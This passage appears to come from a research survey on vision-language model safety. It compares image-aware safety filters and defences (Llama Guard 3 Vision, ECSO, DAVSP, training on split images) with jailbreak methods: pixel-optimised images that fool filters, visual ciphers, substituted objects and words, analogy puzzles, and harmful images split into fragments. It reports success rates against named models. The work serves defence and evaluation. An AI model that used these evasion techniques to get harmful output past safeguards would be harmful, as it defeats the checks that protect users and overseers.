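To catch a harmful scene, a filter has to process the picture as well as any text in it. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that is itself a VLM. Meta fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to label conversations as safe or unsafe under 13 categories of harm. The filter can judge either the request or the answer. The table compares it with GPT-4o on the same task, using Meta's internal test set.

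| Task | Filter | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the request | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| Judging the request | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Judging the answer | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Judging the answer | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 24.3% |

GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item, and Chi and colleagues counted that as a verdict of "unsafe", which inflates its false alarms.

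Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than a third of the harmful requests. Chi and colleagues explain that requests with images are often ambiguous. If a user asks how to buy "this" and the picture shows several objects, it's unclear from the request which one the user means, but the model's answer usually makes this clear.

Optimised images can also fool a filter built from a neural network. With full access to a filter's weights, Chi and colleagues optimised the images in 100 harmful conversations to make it output "safe". Changing each pixel value by at most 3% of its range raised the share of harmful requests that passed from 21% to 70%, and removing the limit raised it to 82%. The filter was much harder to fool when it judged the answers. The share of those that passed rose from 6% to 22% with the 3% limit and to 27% without it.

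These images only had to get past the filter, whereas a real attacker's image must also jailbreak the model. A real attacker may also lack the filter's weights. Chi and colleagues also used the harmful answer in the optimisation, although a working filter would have hidden it from the attacker. They therefore regard their results as an upper bound on the risk in practice.

### Checking the answer

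An attacker can present a request as typed text, a typographic image, a hidden picture or a code, but the harmful instructions in the answer are normally in ordinary language because the attacker wants to read them. A filter that checks only the answer's text can therefore, in principle, catch every family of attack without decoding the request. The image's pixels also can't directly affect the filter's decision. Llama Guard 3 Vision does receive the image when it classifies an answer, so an optimised image could still make it misclassify the answer. Chi and colleagues suggest adding a text-only filter for this reason.

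One attack by Azulay and colleagues writes the request in an invented visual code. They tried a small text-only filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on the answers to this attack, and it flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals. The researchers attribute the compliant answers it missed partly to the filter's small size and partly to mistakes by their own judges, who may have labelled some harmless answers as compliant.

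The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack and includes answers the filter marked "controversial" as well as "unsafe". A product that blocked both might also block many ordinary answers. Refusals are a weak test of this risk because they are easy to recognise as safe.

An attacker can also ask for the answer in a code such as Base64, which a text filter would have to decode before it could classify the answer. A filter that reads only the answer can't determine whether a short reply such as "Yes, the second one" is harmless or dangerous.

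### Turning the image into a caption

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, use the VLM as its own filter. Their method, ECSO, has four steps:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The VLM judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise, the VLM writes a caption that describes the parts of the image relevant to the question.
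4. The VLM answers again using the caption in place of the image, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The last step turns the request into plain text, so that the model can refuse it as it learnt to refuse harmful text. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers that were harmless on the eight plainly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench.

| Image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
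|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written phrase | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Picture and phrase | 48.8% | 86.4% |

(The paper prints lower averages for the last two rows without ECSO, 31.7% and 32.1%, but its figures for the individual scenarios give the values in the table, which also match the improvements it reports.)

Typed versions of the same questions, without ECSO, drew harmless answers only 81.9% of the time. ECSO did better, even though its final step also uses only text. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the added instruction. If so, some of the gain on images must also come from the instruction.

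A second test set, VLSafe, pairs harmful typed questions with harmless images. ECSO raised the share of harmless answers on this set from about 20% to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues left the image in at the final step, the share was still 85.6%, so most of the improvement on VLSafe didn't depend on removing the image. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful part.

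The method relies on the VLM recognising harm in its own answers. LLaVA-1.5 7B did this with over 95% accuracy on a set of 1,000 answers, half of them unsafe. The method also relies on the language model having learnt to refuse harmful typed requests. Gou and colleagues warn that any gaps in that training will remain.

Across five VLMs and three tests of general ability, the models wrongly flagged only 0% to 4.6% of their answers to harmless questions. A false alarm also does less damage than in an ordinary filter, because the model still answers from the caption. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every answer needs a check and a flagged one also needs a caption and a second answer.

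Developers can also use ECSO to produce training data. Gou and colleagues replaced the answers in VLGuard with ones from ECSO and fine-tuned LLaVA on them. The resulting model was safer than one trained on the original answers, and it got this benefit without having to run the filter.

### A trained border around the image

Defenders can make a model refuse by optimising pixels, the same technique attackers use to make it comply. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each image slightly and surrounds it with a border of trained pixels, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The method first computes a version of the refusal direction from harmless requests and refused harmful ones, then trains the border to move harmful requests further along it and keep harmless ones from moving far along it. In use, the border always comes with a typed safety instruction.

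The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model resisted, with another language model as the judge.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 13B, FigStep | LLaVA-1.5 13B, picture and phrase | Qwen2-VL 7B, FigStep | Qwen2-VL 7B, picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 65.5% | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| Typed instruction only | 44.2% | 82.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Border and instruction | 84.2% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

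The border made a large difference on LLaVA, including on FigStep, which Zhang, Li and colleagues had not used in training. On Qwen2-VL, nearly all the protection came from the typed instruction. The border also helped somewhat against optimised images. In a test of 100 requests, LLaVA resisted 93% with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels.

The full defence lowered LLaVA's score on MME, a test of general ability, from 1,818 to 1,602. The instruction alone lowered it to 1,538, so the border doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added the border only after ECSO had flagged an answer, LLaVA avoided most of the loss and resisted 86.8% of FigStep requests. Adding the border to every image raised resistance to 94.2% but brought the loss back.

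With DAVSP, the model itself writes the refusal, so even a refusal in a model's own words doesn't prove that its training was responsible.

### False alarms and stacked defences

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can be a serious problem in a product. The error rates for Llama Guard 3 Vision imply that about 30% of the answers in Meta's test were harmful, and the share in ordinary use is surely far lower. If it were 1 in 1,000, then out of 100,000 answers the filter would catch about 92 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,600 of the harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. The developer could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more harmful answers.

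Each filter also adds false alarms. If the request filter wrongly flags 5.2% of harmless conversations and the answer filter 1.6%, and their errors are independent, the two together block 6.7% of them. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a set of tests for such filters, includes harmless combinations of image and text to measure the rate of false refusals.

Even several defences together don't make a product secure. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52.8% success rate against leading commercial models that combine safety training with filters.

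### Telling the model and the filters apart

Suppose that input filters block a share f of harmful requests, that the model gives no harmful answer to a share r of those that remain, and that an output filter blocks a share g of the harmful answers. Then

ASR = (1 − f)(1 − r)(1 − g)

A product without filters has an ASR of 3% if its model resists 97% of requests. A product whose model resists only 70% has the same ASR if its input filters block half of the requests and its output filter catches 80% of the harmful answers, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. An outsider who measures 3% can't tell these two products apart. The low rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the two 2026 studies were also measured from outside, so they include the effect of whatever filters those products had.

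Researchers who run an open model on their own computers control which filters surround it. The white-box attacks of Rashid, Dasu and colleagues required direct access to the weights of Qwen3-VL and Llama-4-Scout. The only filter in their study merges the pieces of split images and doesn't affect single images. At least 60% of the attacks therefore failed because of the models themselves or weaknesses in the attacks. Wei, Li and colleagues also ran their models directly, because they had to read the internal states, so the large drop in ASR they found between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL can't be due to a company's filters. Public weights alone don't rule out such filters, because a company that hosts an open model may add its own.

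Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested models without any defence, using the same requests and judge. Qwen2-VL 7B resisted 73.6% of FigStep requests, while the older LLaVA-1.5 13B resisted only 43.0%. On images with a picture and a phrase, however, Qwen2-VL did slightly worse than LLaVA, so its greater resistance to FigStep did not extend to all images containing readable text.

In such comparisons, the improvement can be attributed to training only in a broad sense, because the models differ in their underlying language models, data and ability to read images as well as in any preference optimisation.

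*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) collects 13 attacks and 15 defences in one toolbox, which makes it easier to test the same open model with and without a defence. For a closed model, only the developer can switch off the filters and repeat the attack.

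## Harmful requests that current safety training still misses

Current models refuse most of the older attacks, but they may have learnt either to recognise a harmful request in any form or to refuse only certain forms, such as a photograph of a weapon. Researchers can test which by expressing a harmful request in a form that the training probably didn't include. A model that recognises harmful meaning should still refuse, provided it understands the request.

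### Meaning that the model has to infer

Azulay and colleagues built four attacks that never state the harmful request openly. The model has to work it out from invented symbols, a scene where a harmless object replaces a harmful one, printed material where a harmless word replaces a harmful one, or picture puzzles based on analogies. They also made text-only versions for comparison, using the same version for both replacement attacks.

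Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests, first for the visual version, then the text version. Attacks in the first three rows get five attempts per request, and the attack in the last row gets several combinations of puzzles.

| Attack (visual / text) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
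| Symbols (cipher) | 8.2 / 5.7% | 14.5 / 15.1% | 97.5 / 89.3% | 40.9 / 10.7% | 86.2 / 86.8% | 87.4 / 84.9% |
| Replaced object | 11.5 / 16.9% | 45.6 / 19.0% | 52.0 / 58.8% | 4.1 / 8.1% | 35.6 / 29.5% | 41.1 / 39.0% |
| Replaced word | 14.4 / 16.9% | 48.6 / 19.0% | 32.8 / 58.8% | 12.9 / 8.1% | 51.5 / 29.5% | 58.1 / 39.0% |
| Analogy puzzle | 13.2 / 24.5% | 6.3% / not reported | 52.2 / 67.9% | 13.8 / 39.6% | 29.6 / 51.6% | 38.4 / 62.3% |

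In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all five older attacks, but the word-replacement attack succeeded on almost half of the requests. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant model overall. Its failures against this attack were concentrated in misinformation, where the attack succeeded on 50% of requests, and it gave no harmful answers in the chemical and biological category.

The cipher allows the cleanest comparison between images and text because its image and text versions encode the same words. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a large gap between the two. On GPT-5.2, the difference was four requests.

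The text version of the attack succeeded more often than the image version in 12 of the table's 23 comparisons, including all five for the puzzles, which suggests that the safety gap is not purely visual. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 89.3% of the requests in coded text, so its refusals failed on unusual text as well as on images.

The replacement attacks are harder to compare because a scene and a written passage may not give equally good clues. The scoring is also unclear. Azulay and colleagues write in an appendix that they counted partly compliant answers as successes for the replaced words, but elsewhere they count only full compliance. If the appendix is correct, the visual results in that row may look too high compared with the text results.

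Some of these inputs contain several images, so they aren't single-image attacks. Part of their success may come from the number of images rather than the hidden meaning.

### Refusals and misreadings

Azulay and colleagues' scoring separates refusals from misreadings. These are the shares for the cipher, across all attempts:

| Model and version | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
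|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, visual | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, visual | 20.3% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 61.6% |

Qwen3-VL 32B complied about equally often with both versions, but it refused the visual one less often because it misread more of those requests. Claude refused half as often when the code was in an image, and many answers that would otherwise have been refusals or harmful were off topic.

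Claude also misunderstood more of the visual puzzles than the text ones (67.8% against 37.1%), though it refused the visual ones less often (25.8% against 37.9%). The text puzzles therefore succeeded more often because Claude could solve more of them. So at least some of the 12 comparisons in which text did better reflect poor reading of images rather than better safety.

### Signs of refusal inside the model

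In a preliminary test on Qwen3-VL 32B, Azulay and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal state aligned with the refusal direction just before it answered. In the late layers, the alignment was strongest for harmful text, moderate for openly harmful images, and much weaker when a harmless object or word stood in for the harmful one.

Azulay and colleagues also studied Qwen3-VL 8B with the logit lens, which turns the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next word. On 20 images with a replaced object, words for dangerous things remained likely in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the model infers the danger from the context but that this doesn't trigger a refusal.

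This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The two measurements come from different models, and in the logit-lens test the model only had to give a one-word description. Qwen3-VL 32B also misunderstood 62.6% of the requests with a replaced object, so it may have failed to refuse some of them because it missed the harm. The refusal signal was weak for the text version too, so the result doesn't show that images in particular weaken it. A stronger test would restore the signal and check whether the refusals return.

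Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared text and images more systematically in ten open models, combining 472 harmful intents with different typed queries and images. When the typed query was neutral and the harmful content was in a picture, the models refused between 10% and 93% of the time. When the image showed the harmful request as written text, they refused between 62% and 100% of the time. Every model refused requests written in the image more often than those conveyed by a picture.

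The team then searched for individual neurons that cause refusals. For harmful text, they found 88 per model on average, less than 0.01% of all neurons, and suppressing these lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful images, they found at most nine, and suppressing them had no consistent effect.

Refusals in these models seem to depend mainly on a mechanism for text, but the search could miss a visual mechanism spread over many neurons. Qwen3-VL 8B still refused 89% of the harmful pictures, and some current open models refuse harmful scenes that contain no harmful words.

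### Meaning or surface cues

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model understood the harm. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to serve a dish, which is harmless if the food is fresh and harmful if it has spoiled. A model has to combine the question with the picture to get both cases right.

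They examined five public test sets meant to measure this ability and found a shortcut in each. The images alone could predict which cases were unsafe. For pairs of questions about the same image, a probe that never received the image scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To remove such shortcuts, they paired both safe and hazardous scenes with requests to observe and requests to act, so that neither the scene nor the request alone is enough to predict the answer.

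In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) changed the detail that made a case dangerous so that the case became safe, then checked whether models changed their answers accordingly. Eleven VLMs got this right only 30% to 58% of the time. Many of their safe answers must therefore depend on something other than the actual danger.

### Harm spread over several pieces

Rashid and Dasu split harmful images into pieces, none of which looks harmful enough on its own for a model to refuse. On JailbreakV, this raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 41.9% on GPT-5.2 and from 17.8% to 62.9% on Llama-4-Scout.

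Dividing an image might simply make it harder to read. A controlled experiment tested this on Llama-4-Scout with 500 harmful items from JailbreakV-28K. Every input had three fragments of equal size and the same total harmful content. The inputs differed only in whether that content was in one fragment or spread over two or three.

They measured refusal by comparing how likely the model was to continue with a fixed refusal and with a fixed compliant answer:

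P(refusal) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the average log-likelihoods per token of the refusal and the compliant answer. With the harm in one fragment, the refusal probability was about 83%, so refusal was about five times as likely as compliance on this measure. With the harm spread over all three fragments, it was about 44%, slightly less likely than compliance. Each fragment alone had a refusal probability of at most 14%. These probabilities are not the shares of requests that the model would refuse.

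Rashid and Dasu also asked the model a neutral question about what the fragments showed together. It identified the content more than 90% of the time, even when the content was fully spread out. Because recognition barely changed while refusal fell, the problem lies mainly in the link between recognising the content and refusing, which safety training is supposed to build, rather than in the model's ability to see the content.

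In the same experiment, the model usually favoured refusal when one of the three fragments was plainly harmful, so the three-fragment format alone did not defeat it. It failed when the harm emerged only from the combination. The model seems to have learnt to respond to visible signs of harm rather than to understand what the whole input means.

Another possible explanation is that the model refuses less often because it is less sure what the image shows, even though it still answers most recognition questions correctly. Measuring the model's confidence would help rule this out. The experiment also can't show whether Meta's safety training included only intact images.

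### Training on the pieces or putting them back together

If the training lacked divided images, adding some should help. Rashid and Dasu took 1,000 safety examples from MM-RLHF and made three divided copies of each image. They kept the same preferred and rejected answers for every copy and averaged the DPO loss over the original and its three copies. This method needs no new human labels and rewards the model for responding the same way however the image is divided.

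They compared the retrained Llama-4-Scout with a defence that merges all the images in a request into one and screens the result with Llama Guard 3 Vision. The "optimised attack" in the table uses harmless-looking images that the model's encoder treats like the harmful pieces.

| | No defence | DPO with divided copies | Merging and screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct attack | 62.9% | 44.5% | 17.2% |
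| ASR, optimised attack | 55.7% | 45.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on harmless tasks with several images | 79.7% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused or blocked | 0.8% | 1.4% | 8.8% |

The training took few resources but left the model far from safe, with an ASR still more than twice the 17.8% for intact images. More data might lower the ASR further, since 1,000 examples is far fewer than developers normally use. The ASR also fell by about 15 percentage points for ways of dividing an image that the training hadn't included, so the model must have learnt something more general than the particular divisions in its examples.

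However, Rashid and Dasu compared the retrained model only with the original. Some of the improvement could have come from adding 1,000 safety examples of any kind. Training a second copy on the same examples with every image intact would show how much the divided images contributed.

Merging the pieces recreates the intact image, so the direct attack's success rate returned to about what it was for an intact image. But people often send several images because they want the model to compare them. Merging mostly hurt performance on tasks such as spotting differences or finding which image contains an object, which become difficult or meaningless once the images are combined.

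A developer could avoid much of this loss by merging a copy of the images for the filter and giving the model the originals. The comparison doesn't include this version. It would probably still catch many direct attacks, but it might do less against optimised ones, because merging works against those partly by disrupting the model's input.

Software that merges images only when their edges match is another way to protect ordinary requests. It missed only 3.75% of the divided images in Rashid and Dasu's test, but the optimised attack gets past it because its images aren't visible pieces of a larger one. Filters that look for harmful pictures have the same difficulty with this attack. On GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter helped reduce the direct attack's success rate on JailbreakV to 26.3%, but the optimised attack reached 36.8%. Filters that check the model's answer don't need to find harm in the images.

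### Whether safety training must cover every form

Rashid and Dasu conclude that developers should extend safety training to every kind of input that capability training covers. For example, a model that can understand divided images should also learn to refuse harmful ones. This recommendation applies the idea of mismatched generalisation.

The best controlled support comes from a different setting, where the user requests a location in an image and the model gives it as a point or a box. A robot or a software agent can act on such an answer directly. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked each harmful question about an image twice, once for an answer in words and once for a location.

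Five models refused an average of 62.9% of directly harmful requests when answering in words, but 19.4% when answering with a location. One open model, VisionReasoner 7B, produced written reasoning in favour of refusing for 64.5% of requests involving social stereotypes, but then gave a location in over 99% of cases.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on different sets of examples. The first two columns below show the refusal rate for directly harmful requests, and the last column shows the rate for harmless requests from a separate test.

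| Safety examples added | Harmful, location | Harmful, words | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Answers in words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

Safety examples with answers in words didn't help with location requests, while examples with answers in the form that training had lacked nearly solved the problem. This is strong evidence that coverage matters, although it concerns the form of the answer rather than the input. The examples were used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so again closing the gap didn't require preference optimisation.

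But the results also show that developers don't always need examples of every form. Training on locations alone also made the model refuse harmful requests for answers in words more often. Training on both kinds of example raised refusals of harmful requests for locations from 4.9% to 68.9% in a third area, robot safety, which the training had left out. Refusals apparently spread between forms more easily in some directions than in others.

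*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that each form of harmful request needs its own safety data. It finds that refusal directions computed from text also work for images and video, and uses them to strengthen refusals in five models without multimodal safety data or retraining. The largest gain was 59.4%, in refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL. If models refuse text and image requests partly through the same mechanism, developers may be able to strengthen it once for many forms of request.

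Covering every form separately also seems impractical, because ten independent ways of altering an input allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. The coverage argument is therefore more useful as a guide to likely weaknesses than as a literal requirement. A developer who teaches a model a new ability should test whether refusals extend to it, and add training examples if they don't.

Those examples need to include harmless requests in the same form. In the table above, training on locations alone more than tripled refusals of harmless requests, and using both kinds of example prevented most of that increase. *Decompose, Recompose, and Conquer*, a 2024 workshop paper, found a similar problem in six leading models of the time. Those with adequate safeguards against harmful requests spread over several images also tended to refuse harmless requests encoded in a similar way. They may have learnt to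 treat the encoding itself as a warning sign.

### Whether better models will close the gap

These failures may shrink as models improve, because a model that reads a scene better can also infer more reliably what someone wants to do with the information. The cipher results are consistent with this, since the visual version succeeded on 97.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the two models may also differ in their safety training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the attacks using replaced objects and words about as well as Gemini 3 Flash, or worse.

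Azulay and colleagues make the opposite point. Many of their attacks failed because the model misread the images, so better models could be easier to attack. If u is the share of harmful requests that a model understands, and r the share of those that it refuses, then roughly

ASR = u × (1 − r)

If a model understands 30% of the requests and refuses half of those, its attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. If a later version understands 90% and still refuses half, the ASR rises to 45%. To keep the ASR at 15%, the later version has to refuse 83% of the requests it understands.

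Qwen3-VL 235B misunderstood 64.2% of requests with a replaced object, complied fully with 29.2% and refused only 1.6%. If its vision improved but its refusals did not, it could comply with many more of these requests.

Rashid and Dasu found a similar pattern across models. When they divided the images further, the attack success rate on JailbreakV fell to 7.7% on Qwen3-VL and 4.3% on Llama-4-Scout, which often couldn't put the pieces together and produced nonsense. The rate was still 31.5% on GPT-5.2 and 38.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, making the two models that had best resisted intact images the easiest to attack on this test.

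In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 2,676 harmful requests that require reasoning across several images. Models that were better at such reasoning could be more vulnerable, and in many of the supposedly safe answers, the model had misunderstood or evaded the request.

In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B refused 93.4% of harmful pictures paired with a neutral query, but its reasoning version refused only 50.8%. The judge sorted answers only into refusals and compliance, so harmless answers counted as compliance could explain some of the difference. The reasoning version refused 93.9% of the same requests when the image showed them as written text.
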